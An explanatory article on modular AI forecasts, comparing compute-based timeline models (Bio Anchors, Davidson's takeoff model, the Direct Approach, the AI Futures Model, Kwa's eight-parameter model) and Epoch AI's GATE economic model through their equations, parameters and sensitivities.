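# Modular AI forecasts: dividing the question among specialists and combining their answers

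## What is a modular AI forecast, and why split the question?

A modular AI forecast is a prediction about artificial intelligence that forecasters assemble from separate estimates. Take the question of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. Forecasters could weigh everything at once and name a year, or a probability for each year, which is called a holistic forecast. To make a modular forecast, they instead break the question into components, such as the yearly growth of computing power, estimate each one separately, and combine the estimates with a rule, which may be a one-line formula or a large simulation.

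The phrase "most economically valuable work" appears in OpenAI's founding charter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in nearly the same words in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked. They note that the phrase leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that gap is a framing effect, but the second question also asks about deployment. Someone who sees only "2116" can't tell how much of the delay respondents attributed to the machines and how much to the economy.

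### Four kinds of knowledge

The first component is the supply of compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary arithmetic steps. Forecasting it requires knowledge of chip factories, electricity and corporate budgets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates several growth rates for compute, and a forecaster needs the one that matches the question. The world's stock of AI chips from all the major designers, measured by total computing capacity, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity that chipmakers add to that stock each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The compute used in a single training run for a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

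Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes the reverse measure, how much capability rises with a fixed compute budget. The first measure is more convenient for forecasting because it yields a multiplier. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so a laboratory with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The concept is convenient but somewhat crude. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and economic growth based on effective compute, that the concept reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and ignores how a new method may help more at one scale of compute than at another.

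The capability threshold is the amount of effective compute at which forecasters assume that AI reaches a stated ability, here the ability to do most economically valuable work. This amount is unknown, so forecasters have to estimate it. Some start from the computing capacity of the human brain, which requires neuroscience, but estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Sarma and colleagues note that it is also an assumption that as much compute as a brain would be enough for AGI.

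The last component, economic effects, covers what happens to output, wages and employment once the ability exists. The evidence comes from economic history and growth theory, and it is mixed. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after it first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Forecasts in this area often concern transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Modellers quantify this in different ways, for instance as a tenfold acceleration of growth.

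Even the opening question about ability involves some economics. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) told respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today, which makes price part of the definition of ability. They also observe that any forecast of AI's economic effects is unavoidably a joint forecast of what the systems can do and how they spread. According to Sarma and colleagues, computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability first exists and economists when the economy changes, so predictions of AGI by 2030 and of no major effect on labour until 2045 could both come true.

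### A small example

Suppose the threshold lies six orders of magnitude above the effective compute available now. Compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 9.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two rates add, with 0.52 orders of magnitude a year from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. The combining rule divides the six orders of magnitude by this total of about one a year, which gives about six years to reach the threshold.

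Years to threshold = 6 ÷ (0.52 + 0.48) ≈ 6

Now let algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, which is 0.11 orders of magnitude, and leave everything else alone.

Years to threshold = 6 ÷ (0.52 + 0.11) ≈ 9.5

The numbers are illustrative, and the six in particular is invented. The growth rates are at least plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also estimates that effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, which it describes as conservative. The contrast between 1.3 and 3 is plausible too. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra assumed growth of about 30% a year in Bio Anchors, her 2020 compute-based timeline model, and later data put the rate near threefold a year.

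Replacing the model's growth factor of 3.3 with 5, Epoch AI's figure for training compute, lowers the answer to 5.1 years. Using 2.5, the figure for new capacity, raises it to 6.9 years. Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds about one year at the fast algorithmic rate and 1.6 years at the slow one. The model forecasts only when the ability arrives, so if firms then need a decade to reorganise around it, the economic effects will come a decade later.

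### Who supplies the parts

Forecasts that split the question differ a good deal in how far they also split the work, and they can be sorted into three degrees of modularity. In the least modular forecasts, one author divides the model and fills in every component. Having to commit to each number imposes some discipline, but the numbers are only as good as one person's knowledge of four fields. Cotra, who worked largely in this way, wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

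In the middle degree, different researchers write the parts. The border is not sharp, since even Bio Anchors had more than one source. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits the Bio Anchors framework to Carlsmith and Cotra together. In a clearer case from 2025, John Crox reran a successor model by Tom Davidson with growth rates from Epoch AI, so the structure came from one source and the measurements from another. Epoch AI designed GATE to allow such exchanges. It has separate modules for AI development, task automation and the wider economy, so an economist who rejects the third can attach the first to her own growth model. This degree has no procedure for questioning the contributors. The modeller takes numbers from published work, along with whatever definitions came with them.

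The highest degree adds formal elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people. Each component of the question goes to a separate panel of specialists in that component, such as chip analysts or growth economists. The developed examples come from outside AI. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) describes RODOS, a European system for nuclear emergencies prompted by the confused response to Chernobyl. One module estimates the chance that a plant releases contamination, others trace how the plume spreads and settles, and others estimate the harm to people, animals and crops. The output of one group's model becomes the input of the next. The same statisticians were building a system on food poverty for Warwickshire County Council, with sociologists, nutritionists, supply-chain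 experts and crop experts each responsible for a part.

The study by Karger and colleagues comes close to this for AI. They surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a verified record of accuracy, and the general public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth, employment and inequality under each scenario. The survey split the question but did not assign the parts to specialists. Every group answered every part, so economists judged the pace of AI and AI staff forecast GDP.

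### The case for splitting

The main argument for splitting the question is that the relevant knowledge is scattered. Hardly anyone understands chip supply, learning algorithms and growth theory equally well, so a holistic forecaster has to guess at whatever she doesn't know. Smith and colleagues go further and argue that, for very large systems, no single centre could realistically vouch for every statement in one overarching model. The argument depends on specialists forecasting their own component better than outsiders do, which is an empirical question.

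Splitting the question also exposes the assumptions behind a forecast. A reader who sees that a forecast of 2040 assumes 1.3-fold algorithmic progress can object to that assumption, but can do little with the date alone. Karger and colleagues had separate answers on AI progress and on its consequences, so they could trace where experts disagree, which a plain survey would have missed. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less came from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

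A modular forecast is also easier to keep current. Panels keep revising their judgements as data come in, so a single comprehensive model soon goes out of date, while a modular one needs only the revised part replaced. Crox's exercise illustrates the benefit. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the AGI date in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030. But this change was made with hindsight, and the new date has so far only matched current opinion, which doesn't show that it is right.

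### The case against

Splitting a question can miss interactions, where the right value for one component depends on the value of another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models one such interaction, in which the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute goes into experiments, so a chip shortage slows algorithmic progress too. In the small example, if compute growth halves to 0.26 orders of magnitude a year and the algorithms specialist, unaware of the shortage, still forecasts 0.48, the combined forecast is that the gap closes in about 8 years. If algorithmic progress also halves, it takes 12. (The paper's model leaves out research labour, partly to keep the mathematics simple, so the true dependence may be weaker.) Some interactions are feedback loops, in which a model's output raises one of its own inputs, as when AI-driven revenue pays for more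 chips. GATE includes such a loop, but the six-year calculation does not. Separate panels can also contradict each other. In the food system, the price of oil affects both farming and transport, and if two panels assume different prices, their combined forecast cannot come true.

Errors in annual growth rates also compound. Six years of 3-fold progress multiply efficiency by 729, while six years of 1.3-fold progress multiply it by less than 5, so a mistake that looks modest in any one year grows to a factor of about 150. Chained probabilities have a similar problem. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts how the statistician Nate Silver, in August 2015, listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at no more than 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chances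 at 75%. The essay argues that people fail to imagine how different the world must be if the early stages succeed, overlook routes that skip a stage, and favour middling probabilities, so that adding stages drives the estimate for almost anything towards zero. One surprising election proves little about the method, and the essay concedes that a low number in advance may have been reasonable. Unlike chained probabilities, growth rates can err in either direction, but several may err the same way at once, which makes correlated uncertainties a central problem for any combining rule.

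Finally, a formula can make a guess look more precise than it is. The division above gives 6.03 years before rounding, but if the threshold is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the answer moves by three years in either direction. Dividing the question among specialists does not fix this if the model discards their uncertainty. In the early RODOS, the modules passed one another a single set of averages, so each group of scientists' uncertainty about its own part was lost before the next group began. Smith and colleagues consider this practice very misleading.

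## How do compute-based timeline models divide the question?

The six-year calculation in the previous section divides the orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed by the rate at which they are being gained. The main compute-based timeline models all use this basic calculation, but they differ in how they measure the compute still needed, whether AI can speed up progress by doing some of the research itself, and how many separate estimates they require. They also use ranges instead of single numbers. Most run the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value from every range (a Monte Carlo simulation), so the final forecast reflects the uncertainty in each component.

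### Bio Anchors: the distance from biology

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors estimates the year an AI project could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose many running copies would together have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. It divides the question into how much compute training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for that much.

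For the first half, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplies three quantities (TAI is transformative AI):

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the amount of computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. KP^α is the number of data points needed for training. Because α is about 0.8, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

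H, the effective horizon length, is the size of one data point in subjective seconds, meaning how much the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, that may be the length of the sentence. For learning to carry out long plans, it could be years. Compute is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times the compute. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

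She therefore proposed six hypotheses, the biological anchors, about what the requirement should resemble. She gave each its own probability distribution and combined the distributions in a weighted mixture. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to her report.

| Anchor | What guides the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
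| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like computation, H up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like computation, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like computation, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
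| None of these | The requirement exceeds every anchor | none | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula. For evolution, Cotra multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), and gets 10⁴¹ FLOP. She admits that she spent the least time on this hypothesis.

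Cotra then set the probability of values below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷, by less as the values rose. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about a million dollars. If that had been enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability this way. The weights on the anchors are a matter of judgement. Cotra put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or one needing less compute being enough, and wrote that she could see how someone might say a third.

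The second half of the model has three components, which Epoch AI's guide sets out. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a ceiling that depends on the anchor. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Comparing the two halves gives the probability for each year:

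P(attainable by year y) = share of 2020 requirements that are ≤ spending(y) × FLOP per dollar(y) × algorithmic gain(y)

If a project can buy 10³⁰ FLOP in some year and algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, it has 10³² effective FLOP. This is the median of the short-horizon anchor, so that anchor adds half of its 20% weight, or ten percentage points, to the total probability. The lifetime anchor adds most of its 5%, and the evolution anchor, whose median is nine orders of magnitude higher, adds almost nothing.

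The resulting probabilities of transformative AI were about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability can't exceed 90% for any year, because she assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if none of the anchors holds.

Before any of them reaches its ceiling, the three trends add up to about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, well under half the speed in the previous section's example. At that pace, covering the five orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians takes about 13 years. All three trends are set outside the model, so within it, AI systems that are already useful don't speed up chip design or algorithmic progress, or lead to more spending.

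### Davidson: letting AI contribute to its own research

Tom Davidson changed that in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, an interval he calls takeoff. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. Automation also requires enough computing capacity for AI to replace everyone doing the work.

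The distance here is the extra effective compute needed to train the second kind of AI. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible, and his evidence supports different estimates. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and if two more jumps like that would close the gap, it is about five orders of magnitude wide. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest one or two. Davidson says the starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary.

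For the speed, he multiplies three components:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates add. With human investment alone, he gets growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers can still devote a growing share of the world's chips to a single run, and about 0.4 once that share reaches its limit. At an average of 0.5, crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

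The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation at the centre of Davidson's report, replaces these fixed rates with rates that depend on research. People and machines work to improve software and hardware, and each further gain takes more work than the last. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. When the model is fitted to past data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while the equivalent figure for software is about 1.25 doublings.

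AI enters as an additional worker. If AI does a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much labour as before. Plentiful AI labour on the automated tasks can raise output further, up to a limit:

1/(1−x) ≤ increase in research output ≤ 1/(1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The negative number ρ measures how well abundance in one task makes up for scarcity in another. Davidson guesses −0.5, which makes the upper exponent 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies research output by between two and eight. At each step of the simulation, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks speeds up research and GDP growth, which both raise effective compute in the next step.

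His simple division gave eight years. Treating human investment more carefully and adding bottlenecks lengthened this to about 12, and including AI's own contribution then cut it to about five. The Monte Carlo median is lower still, at about three years, partly because the components limit each other. Its 80% range is 0.8 to 12.5 years. If AI that can do everything needs only slightly more compute than today's largest run, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be eight orders of magnitude wide. Excluding such impossible pairs lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

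Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for training requirements, so comparing the dates shows the effect of his other changes. His median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. He attributes about six years of the difference to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending.

The user still sets the training requirement, the gap, and how fast people raise their investment once they "wake up" to AI's potential. Davidson assumes this wake-up will happen when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. He leaves out training data and the lag between building a system and deploying it. Partly because he omits that lag, he stretched the results by eye, and his personal 90th percentile for takeoff is 20 years.

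### The Direct Approach: a threshold from scaling laws

Both models so far derive their compute threshold from biology. Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) objects that this leaves Bio Anchors with a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude and little that anyone can test before human-level AI arrives. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, derives the threshold from measurements of existing language models.

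It starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, roughly how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. This α is unrelated to Cotra's. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because human text is partly unpredictable.

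The useful quantity is L − E. It measures how much evidence each token provides, on average, that a machine wrote the text rather than a person. A judge who reads on accumulates this evidence until she is confident, so the smaller L − E is, the longer she has to read. Leaving out a correction for the chance that she settles on the wrong answer, the number of tokens she needs is about:

k ≈ s × ln(γ/(1−γ)) ÷ (L − E)

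Here γ is the confidence she wants, such as 90%, and s is a slowdown factor, since a human judge needs more text than a perfect statistician would. Barnett and Besiroglu then assume that a machine is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from an expert's. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and most games end sooner, the program plays about as well as a grandmaster. If expert readers can't tell machine-written scientific papers from real ones, the machine can presumably do science.

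The final step is to choose k, convert it into a loss, and use the scaling law to convert the loss into compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses the length of a scientific manuscript as a guide to k, gives an 80% probability that k is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and sets the median slowdown at 53. Values in the middle of those ranges give a threshold of very roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP. The forum post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* uses similar reasoning and gives a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP.

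This method is simpler than using six anchors, but it does not make the threshold much more certain. With the fitted constants, shrinking L − E tenfold takes about three million times the compute. Epoch AI's range for the slowdown factor, from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th, therefore moves the threshold by almost ten orders of magnitude on its own. The range came from an internal poll, because nobody had good data on how quickly trained readers recognize a model's writing. An experiment could measure that, unlike the number of nematodes in the Precambrian.

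The threshold is also an upper bound, because there may be ways to automate science that need less compute than imitating scientists token by token, just as a system can excel at Go without playing like a person. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, points out that the result is a conditional forecast of the most compute that could be needed, not yet a forecast of a date. Epoch AI later tried to correct for the upper bound by shifting the distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest run at the time, though the size of the shift is another judgement. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

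To get a date, Epoch AI adds the same three trends that Cotra used. Transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines much as Cotra does, counts as achieved in year t if

A_t × I_t × F_t > T

where A_t is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I_t the money spent on a training run, F_t the FLOP that a dollar buys and T the threshold. Each trend slows as it nears a ceiling. Spending, for instance, starts at about 61 million dollars for the largest run of 2023 and cannot exceed a share of world output that is itself uncertain, between about 0.01% and 1.5%. In the simulation, 57% of runs crossed the threshold by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median was 2029 and the 10th percentile 2025. Epoch AI presented these as what a well-informed extrapolation implies and not as its own overall view.

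The model is closer to Cotra's than to Davidson's in that it has no feedback from AI to research. But the threshold is a separate component, and the forum post suggests using it in Davidson's simulation.

### The AI Futures Model: the distance from measured task length

By 2025 forecasters could use a new measurement from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes at a given success rate. Time horizons had been doubling steadily. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model, which uses this trend. The group guesses what horizon on coding tasks would suffice for full automation, then extrapolates to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one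 of the forecasters, has said he is unsure whether one month would be enough or a hundred years would be needed.

The first of the model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Until then, AI takes over a growing share of coding, which speeds up research and therefore the growth of effective compute. A shortage of compute for experiments can still slow research, however many coders there are.

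In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all human researchers. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, and its speed depends mostly on how fast research taste improves as systems grow, compared with how fast new ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's parameter values, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The model takes the growth of human labour, the growth of compute and the state of the wider economy as outside inputs.

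With the same values, the median for an Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data.

This model differs from its predecessor mostly in structure. For a similar milestone, the version behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 with median parameters and one assumption about the trend, while the new one gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from modelling automation differently. The older model had left out the diminishing returns to software research and overstated how much AI would help along the way, in part because of a bug. Another year came from adding experiment compute as an input, and the other two came from revised parameters and slower growth in compute and labour. The group says these modelling changes moved its views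 more than the new evidence did.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates, by contrast, shortened its timelines. By the first update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, partly because the group switched to a new version of METR's measurements. In the second-quarter update, the group reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in the model.

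### Kwa's eight-parameter version

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model very complex and wrote a smaller one in about 15 hours. His February 2026 note, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, replaces 33 parameters with eight. It consists of two equations. The first describes how fast software improves:

S′(t) = R(t) · S^(1−β) = (L / (1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

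The second describes how much of the research AI can do:

f(t) = σ( v · [log(C(t)S(t)) − log E_hac] )

The symbols mean the following.

- S(t) is software efficiency at time t, the multiplier from better algorithms, and S′(t) is its rate of change.
- C(t) is physical compute, so C(t)S(t) is the effective compute of the best AI.
- L(t) is human research labour. Kwa supplies both L and C from outside as fixed paths.
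- f(t) is the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the others, so each of those gets L/(1−f).
- R(t) is research output per unit of time, which combines labour and compute.
- α and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labour and to compute. An exponent below 1 means that doubling the input less than doubles research output.
- β (beta) is how quickly software gets harder to improve. At β = 1, doubling S halves the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces.
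- E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks.
- v is the automation velocity. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of e^(1/v).
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

Together the equations make a loop in which more effective compute raises f, a higher f concentrates people on fewer tasks, research output rises, and software improves faster. Kwa's ranges put α at around 0.2, which weakens the loop. When AI automates 99% of tasks and each remaining task gets a hundred times the labour, research output rises only about 2.5-fold. Growth in compute raises output more because it has the larger exponent.

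The eight parameters come from what Kwa calls educated guesses. He assumes that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, that AI had by then automated 25% to 50% of AI research tasks, and that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. Three more ranges fix α, β and ζ. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. (In a figure from November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also gives 2.6-fold growth for compute capacity over a year, though capacity in general may not track what goes into the best system.)

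The median forecast has AI reaching 99% automation of its own research in 2032. The simple division in the previous section gives a similar date. At the midpoints of the ranges, reaching 99% takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, so getting there from January 2026 takes a little under six years, until late 2031. Near the middle of the ranges, the speed-up from automation therefore seems to roughly cancel the slowdown from diminishing returns and slower compute growth.

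The range for v in Kwa's second equation implies that moving from 20% to 99% of tasks takes about 4 to 11 orders of magnitude, while Davidson guessed that his gap, from 20% to 100%, was 4, with a range of 1 to 8. Kwa counts only AI research tasks and Davidson counts tasks across the whole economy, but two models with similar dates can evidently differ a good deal on a central component.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
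|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Basis for the distance | Time horizon that full coding automation would need | Share of research already automated, and how fast it rises with effective compute |
| Limit of automation | AI can take over all coding | AI approaches 100% of research tasks but never gets there |
| Scarce work on one task | Plenty on other tasks helps slightly | Plenty on other tasks doesn't help |
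| Unlimited compute, fixed labour | Progress stays finite | Progress has no limit |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Part of general research ability |

Most of the simplifications push Kwa's dates later. The exception is his treatment of labour and compute, which he argues matters little because the ratio between the two changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant years. Because the smaller model has no separate component for research taste, it cannot describe what happens after AI has taken over research, which is half of what the AI Futures Model is for.

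### What an extra component costs

Kwa mainly objects to one parameter of the larger model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. According to METR, changing this value alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecast depends heavily on whether successive doublings of the horizon get shorter. In a simplified case, effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many fit into five years, and the horizon becomes infinite. If all doublings take equally long, the horizon doubles ten times in five years, about a thousandfold increase. If each is 10% longer than the one before, ten doublings take about eight years. These cases are hard to tell apart from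 a few data points. When Kokotajlo replaced the model's accelerating trend with a plain exponential and kept his other parameters the same, the forecast date moved five years later, to 2034.

So an additional component can make a forecast less reliable even when it represents something real. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary sympathetic to Bio Anchors, also treats the number of assumptions in that model as a weakness. But leaving a component out doesn't remove the uncertainty. Kwa's model can't produce a horizon that grows to infinity because he ruled out that kind of acceleration, which amounts to fixing the troublesome parameter at one value. He says he did this to be conservative, but a reader who looks only at the narrower spread of dates could mistake it for better knowledge.

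A model with few parameters can still give an unstable answer. The Direct Approach uses few parameters to set its threshold, and one of them moves the threshold by ten orders of magnitude. Kwa's results depend mostly on β and v. He reports that setting β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034, and that the median moves past 2036 only with both high diminishing returns and slow automation. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, because he took his ranges from other timeline models and from asking around, so his model agrees with the AI Futures Model partly because the people behind them have read each other's work. He also thinks that testing the model against earlier years is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

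His better argument for the smaller model is that people could measure its inputs. Randomised trials of how much faster researchers work with AI would give f, and repeating them over several years would give v. Kokotajlo wants the same data. He considers the speed-up of coding a much better trend to extrapolate than the time horizon, and uses the horizon because nobody has run a good study of the speed-up every six months.

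## How do integrated economic models connect AI progress to growth?

In Davidson's simulation, GDP growth feeds back into compute, but users still set how eagerly people invest. An integrated economic model has to explain that investment by calculating what it would earn. The most detailed public example is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025 and describes as an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE's default settings produce 23% growth in world output for 2027.

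At the other extreme, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a one-line calculation that multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects AI to raise GDP by a total of 1.1% to 1.6% over a decade.

### From money to compute

The first of GATE's three modules turns spending into effective compute. Society can buy chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better software. Both kinds of research follow the same equation, shown here for software:

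Growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

- S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025.
- I is yearly spending on software research, about $5 billion at the start.
- λ (lambda) is the return to that spending. At the default of 0.14, doubling the budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%.
- φ (phi) is how quickly further gains get harder to find. At the software default of 0.32, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about a fifth. For chips the default is 0.077, and the cut is about 5%.
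- θ (theta) is a constant that makes the equation match recent growth, which Epoch AI puts at 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware.
- Λ falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches a ceiling. Epoch AI calls the ceiling highly speculative, and puts it at 10⁴ in one part of the paper and 10⁵ in another.

A second equation tracks C, the world's stock of effective compute:

Yearly change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + B × H × S

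δ (delta) is the share of chips that wear out each year, 30% by default. B is the money that ends up as new chips, and H is the computation a dollar of chips performs in a year. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only chips bought afterwards.

B is smaller than what investors pay because expanding the supply chain quickly is expensive. With the default settings, each chip costs 3.75 times what it would without bottlenecks when chips are added at a rate of half the existing stock per year, and ten times when the yearly rate equals the whole stock.

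### From compute to automated tasks

The automation module lines up all the tasks that people do for pay, from the easiest for AI to the hardest. The share that AI can do, f, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log E − log E₀) ÷ (log E₁ − log E₀)

E is the effective compute behind the best AI system, E₀ is the level at which automation starts to rise above its initial share f₀, and E₁ is the level at which AI can do everything. Below E₀ the share stays at f₀, and above E₁ it stays at 100%. The default for E₁, one of the model's main inputs, is 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI took this as a rough central estimate from Cotra's Bio Anchors, whose figures are guesses based on brains and evolution. The distance between E₀ and E₁ is Davidson's gap, here about 5.9 orders of magnitude. Since f₀ is 10%, each tenfold increase in E across this gap automates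 about another 15% of all tasks.

E also includes a bonus for inference, the computation a model uses when it is running. By working for longer, a model can solve some problems that its training alone would not cover. By default, 100 times as much inference makes up for a training run one tenth the size, and this substitution stops working once inference has grown 100,000-fold.

Inference compute also determines how much of each task AI can do. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the inference compute assigned to it by the amount needed to replace one worker. Replacing one worker for a year takes 10¹⁵ FLOP on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The 10²⁸ FLOP a year available at the start would run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest if a model could do it.

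### From tasks to output, and back to investment

In the macroeconomic module, people and digital workers together produce the economy's output:

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

W = ( ∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

- Y is world output, about $110 trillion at the start.
- W is the total amount of work done. The integral adds up all tasks i, each with L_i people and N_i digital workers.
- K is physical capital other than computers, and F is anything that nobody can produce more of, such as land. The exponents α (alpha) and μ (mu) measure how much each contributes. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so land doesn't limit growth.
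- A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant.
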